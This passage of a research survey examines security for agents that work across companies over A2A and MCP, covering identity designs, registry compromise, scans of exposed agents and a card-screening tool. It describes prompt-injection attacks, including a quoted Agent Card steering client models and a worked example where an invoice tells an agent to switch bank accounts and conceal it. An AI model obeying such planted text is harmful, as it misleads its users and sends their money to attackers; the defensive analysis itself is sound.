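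Microsoft's AgentMesh, a trust layer in public preview, combines SPIFFE identities with a central set of access rules. Zou and colleagues warn that one careless rule, such as letting an agent use every tool, could grant far too much access. They based this warning on comparing the designs on paper, without testing AgentMesh, and they favor their own design.

### InterSAGE and permissions that can only shrink

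InterSAGE, published in August 2026, adds identity and permission checks to protocols such as A2A. A Global Agent Registry signs an identity card for every agent:

identity card = Sign_registry(agent's identifier, public key, S_max)

S_max lists every permission the agent may ever have. The identifier reflects the developer, the code and the setting the agent runs in, and the registry also checks who operates it. According to Zou and colleagues, someone who stole the operator's login therefore couldn't substitute other code. But the registry checks the code only when it issues the card, so an operator could still change the agent later unless trusted hardware confirms which program is running.

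When two agents meet, the software that guards each agent's private key verifies the other's card and signature. It then calculates which permissions apply to their session:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

The symbol ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear on every list. Suppose A may search fares, book seats and read calendars, while the airline's agent may search fares, book seats and issue refunds. Both may search and book, but if the airline's policy lets new partners only search, the session allows only searching.

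This rule could have stopped the ticket-copying attack on ServiceNow, where an agent that could only read tickets enlisted another that could change them. The session between the two agents would have allowed only reading. But companies often use an outside agent because it can do something their own can't. Taken literally, the rule would prevent A from asking the airline for a refund unless A had permission to issue refunds.

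InterSAGE's published steps for mutual identification also appear to have a flaw. Normally, each side signs a random number that the other has just chosen, to prove that it is taking part now. In InterSAGE, each side signs a number it chose itself, valid for 60 seconds, and the signature doesn't name the recipient. If A contacted a dishonest agent, that agent could forward A's number and signature to C and appear to be A, unless a fuller specification adds a check.

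The two sides then compute a shared secret from the two numbers and signatures:

k = H(A's number, A's signature, B's number, B's signature)

The two sides have just sent each other all four values, so anyone who reads or relays the exchange can compute the same hash, H, and learn the secret. An encrypted connection would keep out eavesdroppers but not a dishonest agent relaying the messages.

InterSAGE also doesn't fully solve the problem of losing track of the customer. An agent can create a child agent with fewer permissions, and revoking the parent's card also revokes the child's. But the child must belong to the same organization as its parent, and Zou and colleagues call delegation to another organization "structurally impossible". A would therefore open one session with B, and B would open a separate one with C, with no signed record of the customer carried from the first session to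 the second.

Zou and colleagues say they prove InterSAGE's security properties, but they leave formal proofs, speed measurements and attack tests to later work. They also exclude prompt injection that leads an agent to misuse its valid permissions. Nobody else appears to have tested the design.

### One-time keys and contact lists in SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and measured a system that lets users decide which agents may contact theirs. The researchers work at Northeastern University. A central service, the Provider, verifies each user's identity and keeps a registry of their agents. In the booking example, SAGA would work like this:

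1. The airline registers its agent with the Provider. It supplies the agent's address, a batch of signed one-time keys and a contact policy listing who may call.
2. The travel company's agent asks the Provider for permission to call. If the policy allows it, the Provider sends the airline's details and one of the one-time keys.
3. The travel company's agent checks the signatures and connects. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret without sending it.
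4. The airline's agent issues an access token encrypted with that secret. The token names the caller's key, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The travel company's agent attaches the token to each request. When the token runs out, it has to ask the Provider for another one-time key.

An agent's owner might set a policy that gives each calendar agent at a partner company ten one-time keys. If each key lets the calendar agent get a token for ten requests, that agent can make at most 100 requests before the owner has to renew its allowance. The owner can also block an agent, although tokens already issued may work until they run out.

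The overhead depends on how often an agent returns to the Provider:

added time = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m / Q⌉

Here m is the number of requests, Q is the number each token permits, and the brackets mean rounding up. The cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds. If the round trip took 158 milliseconds, then at ten requests per token, ten requests would add 0.165 seconds and 100 would add 1.65 seconds. Raising the limit to 100 requests per token would cut the delay for 100 requests to 0.165 seconds, but would let a hijacked agent send ten times as many requests before returning to the Provider.

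In tests with the agents and the Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task. That was about 0.6% of the roughly 28 seconds an expense-report task took without SAGA, and a negligible share of the about six minutes it took to write a blog post.

Syros and colleagues also tested SAGA against eight attacks. It stopped seven, including impersonation, the use of another agent's token and calls from an agent outside the contact policy. In the eighth, a hostile agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long the attack continued. An authenticated partner that asks for a full calendar poses the same problem, so a client using SAGA still needs defenses against hostile messages.

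SAGA has two gaps when agents belong to different companies. Both companies have to use the same Provider, because Syros and colleagues have not designed a way for several Providers to work together. SAGA also links each agent to its owner, not to the customer behind a request, so C would learn that B belongs to the booking service but not which customer B is serving.

### Separate roles for registration and search in OpenAgenet

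The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, published in June 2026 by Xu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, divides the work of a registry among several organizations. A Registrar checks that a company controls its agent's key. A service called the Root then accepts or rejects the entry. Each Discovery node answers searches only for the fields it has permission to cover. A committee records on a blockchain which organizations may run Registrars and Discovery nodes, and each of them also needs a credential from the Root.

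In OpenAgenet, before two agents begin work, the caller signs a request containing its own identity, the recipient's identity, the time, a unique number and a hash of the content. Unlike a DPoP proof, this signature lets the recipient detect any change made to the message in transit. It doesn't stop the recipient from writing a different request to a third agent and signing it with its own key. OpenAgenet leaves limits on delegation to optional extensions.

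Registration doesn't necessarily prove that an agent belongs to a real company either. Xu notes that the registration credential establishes a legal identity only if the Registrar's policy requires checking it. A client looking for an airline would therefore have to know how carefully the Registrar checks legal identities.

Xu measured how quickly new entries became visible to searches. When everything ran on one computer, about 5,000 entries became visible in 21 to 24 seconds, or 208 to 238 a second. In a separate test on three computers, with a different version and workload, 2,000 entries took about eight minutes. Neither test measured the delay that OpenAgenet adds to a request between agents, so the results can't be compared with SAGA's.

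The white paper also describes uses in online shopping, checking data across organizations and scientific research. The software for these uses passed 21 offline checks, but Xu states that the checks are not evidence of the applications running live. OpenAgenet appears to have had no independent evaluation.

### The 2025 proposal to protect data in A2A

In May 2025, a month after A2A's launch, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, suggested seven changes for handling payment details, identity documents and other sensitive data:

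- Tokens for sensitive operations would expire after 30 seconds to five minutes.
- The user would confirm a sensitive transaction with a second proof of identity, such as a code or fingerprint.
- A token would permit one specific action, such as a $1,000 payment to a named hotel.
- Messages would have a consent field stating what data an agent wants to share, with whom and why.
- Sensitive data would go directly from the user to the service that needs it.
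- The user could approve several related payments at once.
- A2A would support payment rules such as the European Union's PSD2.

In one example, a customer approves $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi in one step. The assistant gets a five-minute token from the bank and gives it to the booking agent. The bank then asks the customer to confirm before paying. The assistant shares only the customer's free dates, not the full calendar, which includes medical appointments.

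This would greatly limit what an attacker could do with a stolen token, and a single approval may keep users from clicking through a series of requests without reading them. But in the example the token still passes from one agent to another, despite the principle of direct transfer. The seven changes limit the token's lifetime and purpose but don't include a way to tie it to the right agent's key, so they would work best with DPoP or mutual TLS. Lotfi and colleagues also point out that the proposal focuses on tokens and doesn't examine wider weaknesses in the protocol's structure.

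Version 1.0 of A2A has a rule close to only one of the seven changes, direct transfer. It normally requires an agent to receive credentials outside the A2A conversation. It is unclear whether the proposal influenced this rule. The specification still has no consent field and sets no maximum lifetime for tokens. Companies can adopt most of the changes themselves, and AP2 addresses some of the same problems for payments.

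### Where the standards stand

The basic parts of signed delegation are already standardized. The IETF published standards for token exchange and for tokens tied to mutual TLS certificates in 2020, and for DPoP in 2023. These standards were not written for AI agents, and A2A doesn't require any of them. Work on how agents from different companies should combine them is unfinished.

Proposals at the IETF include identity chaining and the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which adds a signed entry each time one agent passes a person's task to another. Both have circulated as Internet-Drafts. An individual can submit such a draft, so its existence doesn't mean the IETF supports it, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. Zou and colleagues still described the provenance protocol as a draft in August 2026.

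The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, published a white paper on identity management for AI agents in October 2025. According to Zou and colleagues, it catalogs the gaps in OAuth and OpenID Connect and surveys possible extensions. It is not a specification, so software cannot conform to it. OpenID Connect for Agents, a separate proposal from September 2025, defines standard entries for an agent's identity and its delegation chain. Despite its name and the version number 1.0, it is one researcher's paper, not a foundation standard.

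NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents in February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. The project would produce practical guidance for companies rather than a new protocol.

### The dispute over central registries

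InterSAGE, SAGA and OpenAgenet all depend on a registry or a similar authority, which A2A leaves out by design. Supporters of such an authority argue that somebody has to check who owns each agent and cut off dishonest ones. If a shared registry revokes a bad agent's entry, clients that check for revoked entries often enough don't each have to discover the problem for themselves.

An organization with that power can also use it unfairly, by rejecting a competitor, delaying an application or favoring its own agents in search results. Even an honest SAGA Provider can observe which agents contact one another, which might reveal that two companies are negotiating. OpenAgenet's separate roles are meant to prevent one organization from gaining this much control. But in a snapshot of its public pilot, one official Registrar had registered 18,938 of 22,088 entries (86%) and had permission to cover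 every field.

A registry is also an attractive target. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows what an attacker could do after taking over parts of SAGA's Provider. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also helped design SAGA, so the study isn't independent, but it is unusually critical for a self-assessment.

The attacker could admit users without checking their identities, copy email addresses and passwords, ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent, or allow calls that a contact policy forbids. The attacker could also lock a person out permanently, because SAGA allows one account per person and a corrupted registration could take up that account even after the operator had repaired the system.

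Running several copies of the Provider doesn't prevent these attacks. SAGA's recommended arrangement keeps working when fewer than half the copies crash, but it assumes that none of them gives false information. Laws and colleagues tested three ways of handling copies that do.

| Protection | Requests handled, compared with ordinary SAGA | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A large majority of copies has to agree on every operation | About 1% | Prevents the attacks while enough copies are honest |
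| Software monitors the Provider's logs | About 95% | Detects suspicious behavior |
| Agents send test requests and check the answers | About 85% | Detects wrong answers |

The two lower-overhead methods may detect an attack only after it has done harm, and they can't recover passwords that an attacker has already copied. Laws and colleagues also tested a combination of methods that reserves the strongest protection for the most sensitive agents. At best, it took twice as long as ordinary SAGA to answer a request.

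Using several registries would reduce the damage if one failed, but they would have to recognize one another's decisions. InterSAGE allows for this but doesn't define the rules, and it acknowledges that the compromise of a registry "would be catastrophic". Xu also acknowledges that a compromised Root or a captured committee could produce false evidence that looks valid.

Designers can limit what a dishonest registry can forge. In SAGA, the owner signs an agent's address and keys, and callers check that signature. A dishonest Provider can hide the airline's agent, but it shouldn't be able to send callers to an impostor, as the fake directory did with Fetch.ai's software. This protection depends on an outside authority issuing the certificates that link owners to their keys. In the version Syros and colleagues built and tested, the certificate authority was part of the Provider, so an attacker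 who controlled both could issue a false certificate in the airline's name.

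## How many outside-facing agents are exposed, and what has been attacked

A2A has no central registry, so to count the agents that use it, researchers have to request an Agent Card from one web address after another. They have found a few hundred public cards, far fewer than one would expect from the publicity around the protocol. They have also found thousands of exposed MCP servers.

### The scan of 36.1 million domains

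*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the largest search. The researchers requested an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves copies of public web pages. They kept only replies with all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires, which left 310 different cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

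The true number of public cards is probably higher. The researchers searched registered domains such as `example.com`, so they would probably have missed a card on a subdomain such as `agents.example.com`. Their check may also have rejected cards in the older 0.3 format, even if the agents behind them still worked.

Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched for cards on 22,341 web hosts where they should be more common. The hosts, which included developer portals and documentation sites, came from APIs.io, a catalog of the interfaces that companies offer to other companies' software. Lane works on the catalog and sells consulting on such interfaces. He checked both the current path for cards and the one A2A used before version 0.3. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, about 0.3% had a card, for a total of 65 providers. Fifteen of them still used the old path,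 where current clients don't look.

Lane reports that only 10 of the 65 cards passed all his structural checks and that 41 had serious faults. These grades are less reliable than his count. He treats `supportedInterfaces` as a mistake, although version 1.0 requires it, and he expects the address and protocol version at the top level of the card, where version 1.0 no longer puts them. Some of the 41 may therefore be correct, but others, such as the 12 cards whose skills are not in a list, are broken under either version.

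A card doesn't always lead to an A2A agent either. Lane found that the cards of Pydantic, a software company, and Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings, point to MCP servers. He thinks companies publish cards because no other widely known file describes what an agent can use on their site. Either count may therefore include services that don't use A2A.

### What the 310 cards contained

Two people independently read all 310 cards and labeled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300, or 96.8%. Most cards were plainly benign, so two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would already have agreed on 83.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance:

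κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.9677 − 0.8351) / (1 − 0.8351) = 0.804

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing them, the two readers classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't break down the 27 suspicious cards by type of fault. They also don't say how many of the 310 cards were signed or required a login, so the scan doesn't show how many of these agents accept work from anyone. The labels apply only to the wording of each card, so a dishonest agent could have a benign card.

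The malicious card came from the domain emc2ai.io and advertised an agent called Einstein. It included claims such as "94.7% accuracy" and a statement that, for crypto agents and blockchain tools, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A person would take this for advertising, but a client's model might treat it as an instruction. Calling the card malicious is a strict judgment. The researchers don't report that any client acted on it, or that they found a card with instructions to send away a user's data, like Keysight's demonstration card.

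### How SECCARD screens a card

The same researchers built SECCARD, a tool that checks a card before the client's main model reads it. It works in three stages:

1. Software confirms that the card has the required fields.
2. More software looks for warning signs, such as phrases that give orders, unsupported superlatives, addresses inside private networks, lookalike letters and skills that don't match the agent's description. Each sign adds to a score. A total of 3 to 7 makes the card suspicious, and 8 or more makes it malicious.
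3. A separate language model, the judge, reads the name, description, skills and other fields that could influence a client, and gives its own verdict.

The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that misleads it can get a favorable verdict but can't make it do anything else. SECCARD leaves each company to decide how to combine the software's score with the judge's verdict.

The scan had found too few bad cards for a thorough test, so the researchers made their own. They took 60 benign cards from the scan and made ten altered copies of each, one for every type of attack they had identified. They tried nine models as the judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best.

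| Change to the card | Caught by GPT-5.5 | Caught by the weakest judge for that change |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the client's model a direct order | 100% | 52% |
| Makes exaggerated claims to win the client's choice | 100% | 17% |
| Tells a security checker to approve the card | 97% | 20% |
| Misdescribes what a skill does | 98% | 13% |
| Lists harmless skills that are dangerous in combination | 98% | 25% |
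| Adds skills unrelated to the agent's purpose | 95% | 18% |
| Disguises text with lookalike or unusual characters | 100% | 43% |
| Buries an instruction in irrelevant text | 92% | 48% |
| Points to a deceptive address | 93% | 53% |
| Leaves out or contradicts information | 97% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards (its recall) and wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Half the altered cards were meant to be malicious, and the researchers counted one of these as caught only if GPT-5.5 called it malicious. For the other half, either warning was enough.

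These results are for the judge alone, not for the three stages together. The false-positive rate is also imprecise because it is based on 60 cards, and one error in 60 is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. The judges' results on all 310 real cards give a better estimate of their false-positive rate.

| Judge | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Unaltered cards wrongly flagged (of 60) | Real suspicious or malicious cards caught (of 28) | Real benign cards wrongly flagged (of 282) |
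|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the real cards, 25 correctly and 14 incorrectly. A company that rejected every flagged card would lose some legitimate agents, and a company that had a person review each one would need time to deal with many false alarms.

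The two false-positive columns are hard to reconcile. The researchers say they drew the 60 unaltered cards at random from the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged about a quarter of all benign cards, so it should have flagged about 16 of the 60, but it flagged only three. Every other judge also did better on the 60 cards than on the full set. Either the sample was unusually easy by chance or the two tests differed in some way, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The 5.0% rate is therefore safer to rely on than the 1.7% in the paper's summary.

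In another test, on 260 cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented, recall ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. None of these tests included an attacker who checks a card against the judge and rewrites it until it passes. They also measured only whether the judge detected the text, not whether a client's model would have followed it.

SECCARD is most useful against text that looks wrong to a careful reader. It can't verify that an agent claiming to book rooms at 40 Oslo hotels actually does so, because nothing in the card would show that the claim was false.

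### What the adoption figures measure

The Linux Foundation, which benefits from good news about the project, reports that the number of organizations supporting A2A grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to over 150 a year later. This doesn't conflict with the count of 310 cards, because an organization can build A2A into a product without putting an agent on the public web. Rijo notes that the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support A2A directly. A company that uses one of them to connect its own agents doesn't add to the count of public cards.

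A picture caption in Rijo's article gives a much less favorable figure for A2A: "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption doesn't explain what counts as using A2A or name the firms, which could be makers of language models, advertising companies or something else. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate a general adoption rate.

Software downloads give another rough comparison with MCP. On PyPI, the main public library for Python, the personal website veda.ng counted 14 million downloads for A2A and 328 million for MCP. These are not counts of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and other software can install it without the developer choosing it. On npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript, the site found only 803 downloads for A2A. That figure depends on which package name it checked, and the Linux Foundation lists JavaScript among the languages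 with a production-ready A2A toolkit.

### What a public scan cannot find

A scan of public domains finds agents whose owners want strangers to find them. Companies that already know each other can use a private registry or exchange addresses directly, as Eon and its customers do. The scan misses their agents if they are on a private network or at unpublished addresses, even though they work across a company boundary.

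A scanner also can't retrieve the fuller cards that some agents show only to logged-in clients, so it may miss the skills that matter most to an attacker, such as issuing refunds.

An agent with a public card isn't necessarily exposed. An airline could publish its agent's card and still refuse every request from companies it had no contract with. The 310 cards are a count of advertised agents, so they don't measure how many agents a stranger could use.

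### How the count of exposed MCP servers compares

The numbers are much larger for MCP servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services reachable from the internet on 28 April 2026, at 8,758 IP addresses in 56 countries. By 6 May the count had passed 21,000. Censys, which sells data from its internet scans, started looking for MCP only on 24 April, so much of this growth may come from the scanner finding existing servers rather than from new ones.

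Censys's scanner contacts a possible MCP server, completes the protocol's opening exchange and asks for a list of what the server offers. Censys did not try to use any of the tools. It sorted the servers by matching their tool names against a long set of search patterns. It classed 1,056 servers as letting clients query databases and 687 as letting them control systems, for example by running commands. About 90 servers advertised tools with names such as `run_command` or `shell_exec`.

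These figures show what the servers advertised, not what a stranger could have done with them. A server might list its tools to anyone but require a password to run them. Some servers are decoys. One called itself a company's production server and offered what looked like API keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a trap for attackers or a test. Many others are copies, with about 43% of the services offering exactly the same set of tools as at least one other, and a single address hosted 177 of them.

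*Exposed by Design* (2026) examined fewer servers more closely. In July 2026 the researchers gathered candidates from eleven sources, including code libraries, scanning companies and directories of MCP servers, and confirmed that about 640 were active. They audited 414 of these and found deficient authentication in 380, or 92%. The study separately counts servers that let a caller run tools without credentials, so 380 is not the number open to everyone. The set of active servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third of four rounds, 193 were missing from the next round three days later.

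Nobody appears to have done a similar audit of A2A agents. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) suggests that the same login flaws might recur in A2A and Agent Network Protocol, but leaves the question to future work. It searched for servers with two commercial scanners, FOFA and Shodan, which may miss those behind firewalls or on private networks.

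Agents built on business platforms are even harder to count. *Total Recon*, a conference talk by two researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, was about finding them (Ben Chaim and Efrat, 2026). Its full title includes the phrase "1000s Of Open Agents In The Wild", but the published notice of the talk gives no exact number, platform names or definition of "open", so the claim can't be reliably compared with the other counts. An agent that answers questions on a company's public help page, for example, might be open by design.

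| Source | What it counted | How it found them | What the count leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guirao Aguilera and colleagues | 310 valid Agent Cards | Requests to 36.1 million domains | Whether a stranger could use the agents |
| Lane | 65 providers with a card | Requests to 22,341 hosts in an API catalog | Whether the services use A2A |
| Censys | 12,520 MCP services, later over 21,000 | Its own scan of the internet | Whether the advertised tools would run |
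| *Exposed by Design* | About 640 active MCP servers | Eleven existing sources, then confirmation | How many servers those sources miss |
| Ben Chaim and Efrat | "1000s" of open agents | Not stated in the talk's notice | What counts as open |

The Censys figure and the A2A scan's 310 are not directly comparable, because Censys counted services, including many at IP addresses with no domain name, while the A2A scan counted files on domains. Still, the difference is so large that better counting is unlikely to remove it. An attacker looking for poorly protected AI systems today would find many more MCP servers than A2A agents.

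### Flaws in products that use A2A

Vulnerability databases have at least two entries for flaws in product features built for A2A. One is BodySnatcher, the flaw in ServiceNow's connections for outside agents. ServiceNow has fixed it, and no one is known to have exploited it.

The other, CVE-2026-77822, affects ContextForge, an IBM gateway that passes requests between agents and the services they use. Anyone with a low-privileged account could use the gateway to send requests into its operator's private network and read the full replies. The attacker has the gateway call an agent at a domain name the attacker controls, then points the name at an internal address once the gateway has approved the name. Google also had to guard against this technique, called DNS rebinding, in its MCP toolbox.

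IBM had already prevented this on every outbound route except the one for calling A2A agents, by making the gateway connect to the address it had checked. A malicious user could exploit the flaw without misleading any language model.

A list of only two entries doesn't show that A2A products are safe. A problem may go unregistered if maintainers consider the behavior intended, as the maintainers of A2A's Python toolkit did with context injection. The flaws that Google, JPMorgan and others fixed in their servers after reports about protocol pivoting don't belong on the list, because they were in MCP software.

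### No confirmed attack in the wild

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker harming a real target through A2A or a similar agent-to-agent protocol. Researchers carried out the attacks in A2ASecBench, those on Fetch.ai's and CoralOS's software, and Unit 42's session smuggling on systems they had set up or controlled. The Einstein card is the closest known case because someone actually published text meant to steer other companies' agents, but it has no known victim.

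Some real incidents involved agents but not an agent-to-agent protocol. All the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and the security failures at ClawHub and Moltbook did not require one agent to deceive another. None of these cases shows anyone exploiting the way one company's agent gives work to another's.

The small number of public agents may be enough to explain the lack of known attacks. Criminals who want to run commands on someone else's computer have easier targets among the exposed MCP servers. Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognizing them. In Unit 42's demonstration, an ordinary user would have seen only a finished news summary. Each company in a chain holds only its own logs, so one that discovered a stolen token might report the theft without ever learning that another company's agent had copied the token.

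Defenders can watch for people searching for targets. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, advises organizations that don't run an MCP server to treat any request for one as reconnaissance and block it. This rule works less well for Agent Cards, because legitimate clients, catalogs and researchers also request cards from domains that may not have one, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did 36.1 million times. Defenders can therefore tell little from a request alone about who sent it or why.

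## The same task inside one platform and across vendors

No published experiment appears to have run the same task and the same attack both on one vendor's platform and across several companies, and there is no confirmed real attack to study. A worked example is therefore the clearest way to compare the two arrangements. Its companies and sums are invented.

Suppose a linen supplier bills a hotel €5,000 for 100 boxes of towels, but only 80 boxes arrived. Four agents handle the dispute:

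1. The intake agent reads the emails and the invoice and writes a summary.
2. The records agent checks how many boxes arrived.
3. The settlement agent works out what the hotel owes.
4. The payment agent pays it.

An attacker who has broken into the supplier's email account sends the hotel an altered invoice. It contains an instruction to use a new bank account for the supplier and not to mention the change. The intake agent obeys and puts the attacker's account number in its summary. The records agent correctly counts 80 boxes, the settlement agent correctly arrives at €4,000, and the payment agent sends the money to the attacker.

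### Who can see the attack and who can stop it

In the first version, the hotel runs all four agents on one vendor's platform. In the second, the hotel runs only the intake agent, while a warehouse company runs the records agent, an accounting firm runs the settlement agent, and a payment company runs the payment agent. These agents pass the task along over A2A. The attacker gets the money in both versions, but the companies' options differ.

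| Question | One platform | Four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the attack? | The operator can trace the account number from the payment back to the invoice | Only the hotel has the invoice; the payment company sees an amount and an account |
| Who can stop it? | The operator can pause all four agents | Each company can refuse its own step, but can't stop the others' agents |
| How far can the damage reach? | Any record the four agents can open, and other customers with the same weak settings | Whatever each company lets the hotel's agent request; the false account number may stay in several companies' files |
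| Who answers for it? | The hotel to its supplier, and the vendor as far as its contract says | The hotel to its supplier, then whichever company the contracts make responsible |

Signed delegation would not have prevented the loss, because the hotel's own agent really did send the false account number.

Using four companies has some security advantages. A misled intake agent can't open the accounting firm's files, whereas on a platform it may be able to recruit any agent in its team, as in the Now Assist attack. The payment company also serves many clients and might notice if several of them start paying the same new account. A platform vendor could look for this pattern too, if its contracts let it examine customers' payments.

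The companies may also want different things. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, identifies conflicting incentives as a source of new failures when several organizations are involved. For example, if the accounting firm earns a fee for each dispute it closes, it has little reason to slow down and question a bank account.

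### When the attacker needs one agent and when all of them

In this example, the attacker needs to mislead only the intake agent, because the others never see the invoice and don't check the account number. If that agent obeys the attacker's instruction 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, no matter which models the other agents use.

The result changes if all four agents read the invoice. An attacker who wants to steal data needs to compromise only one of them if each can send data outside the company. But if all four have to confirm a new bank account before the hotel pays, the attacker has to compromise all of them.

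For illustration, suppose the instruction misleads each agent with probability p = 0.1. If the agents fail independently:

P(all four fail) = p⁴ = 0.0001

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ ≈ 0.34

If all four agents share one weakness, they fail together or not at all, so the probability that at least one fails and the probability that all four fail are both 0.1. A third possibility is that half of each agent's risk comes from a shared weakness. The instruction then misleads all four through that weakness with probability 0.05, and otherwise each agent fails independently just often enough to bring its total probability of failure to 0.1.

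| Illustration, with p = 0.1 for every agent | All four fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| Half of the risk shared | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| One shared weakness | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Independent agents are therefore much safer when all of them must approve an action, but more dangerous when one failure is enough to cause harm. Even a partly shared weakness removes most of the benefit of multiple approvals, since all four agents fail together about 500 times as often as independent ones would. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which also uses illustrative numbers, argues similarly that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, however large the group, while faults in separate models stay local.

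A company can also give several agents the same question and accept the answer most of them support. If three agents each fail independently with probability p = 0.1, at least two fail in 2.8% of cases. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes choosing the answer whose meaning is closest to a large enough group of the others. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers, such as having a model summarize them all, while the proposed method resisted every attack tried. But the method relies on most of the agents being honest. In an open marketplace, an attacker could list several agents under different names, and agents that share a weakness could outvote the rest without colluding.

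### Whether different models make different mistakes

Which row of the table is closest to reality depends on which models the agents run on, not on who owns them. A platform can run its agents on several models, and agents from four companies may all run on the same one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a single shared model as the usual choice within an organization, because it is easier to maintain and more predictable. Across companies, a client may not know which models the other agents use, because the standard fields of an Agent Card don't include the model. The hotel could hire three outside agents for variety and end up with three that run on the same model.

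Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

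*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two answers was better. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, leading models from different providers scored 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model scored only 0.07. But the open-weight models were less accurate, so a company that used one as a checker would get a more independent check with more mistakes. The pattern was also less consistent on a second dataset.

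Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. A statistical model based on pairs of models predicted a rate of about 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

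*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats different vendor names as weak evidence that models are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same models. It cites an experiment in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as independence would predict. It recommends measuring how closely the models' errors match, and measuring again after every update.

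### Whether one attack works on several models

Those studies measured ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can search for wording that misleads several models. The best evidence comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models with text planted in emails, web pages and code (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

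The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked on nine models. A company that adds a different but weaker model may therefore give an attacker an easier way in without making the strongest attacks much harder.

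Attacks sometimes failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten. Four agents that share a model are therefore unlikely to fail together every time, though four with different models are still unlikely to fail independently. The competition may overstate how well attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model for use on another. It also tested single agents on models from 2025, and staff from several of the developers whose models were tested co-wrote the paper.

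*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) argues more strongly that agents need different models to check one another. When GPT-4o both planned a task and checked the plan, it approved nearly all the plans made after an attack. A comparison with another model's plan flagged 71% to 89% of them. But under two of the attacks, the same comparison flagged every plan by DeepSeek-R1, although the attacks had not changed the steps in those plans. The comparison may therefore have detected differences in how the two models plan rather than the attacks.

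### How planted instructions spread through a group

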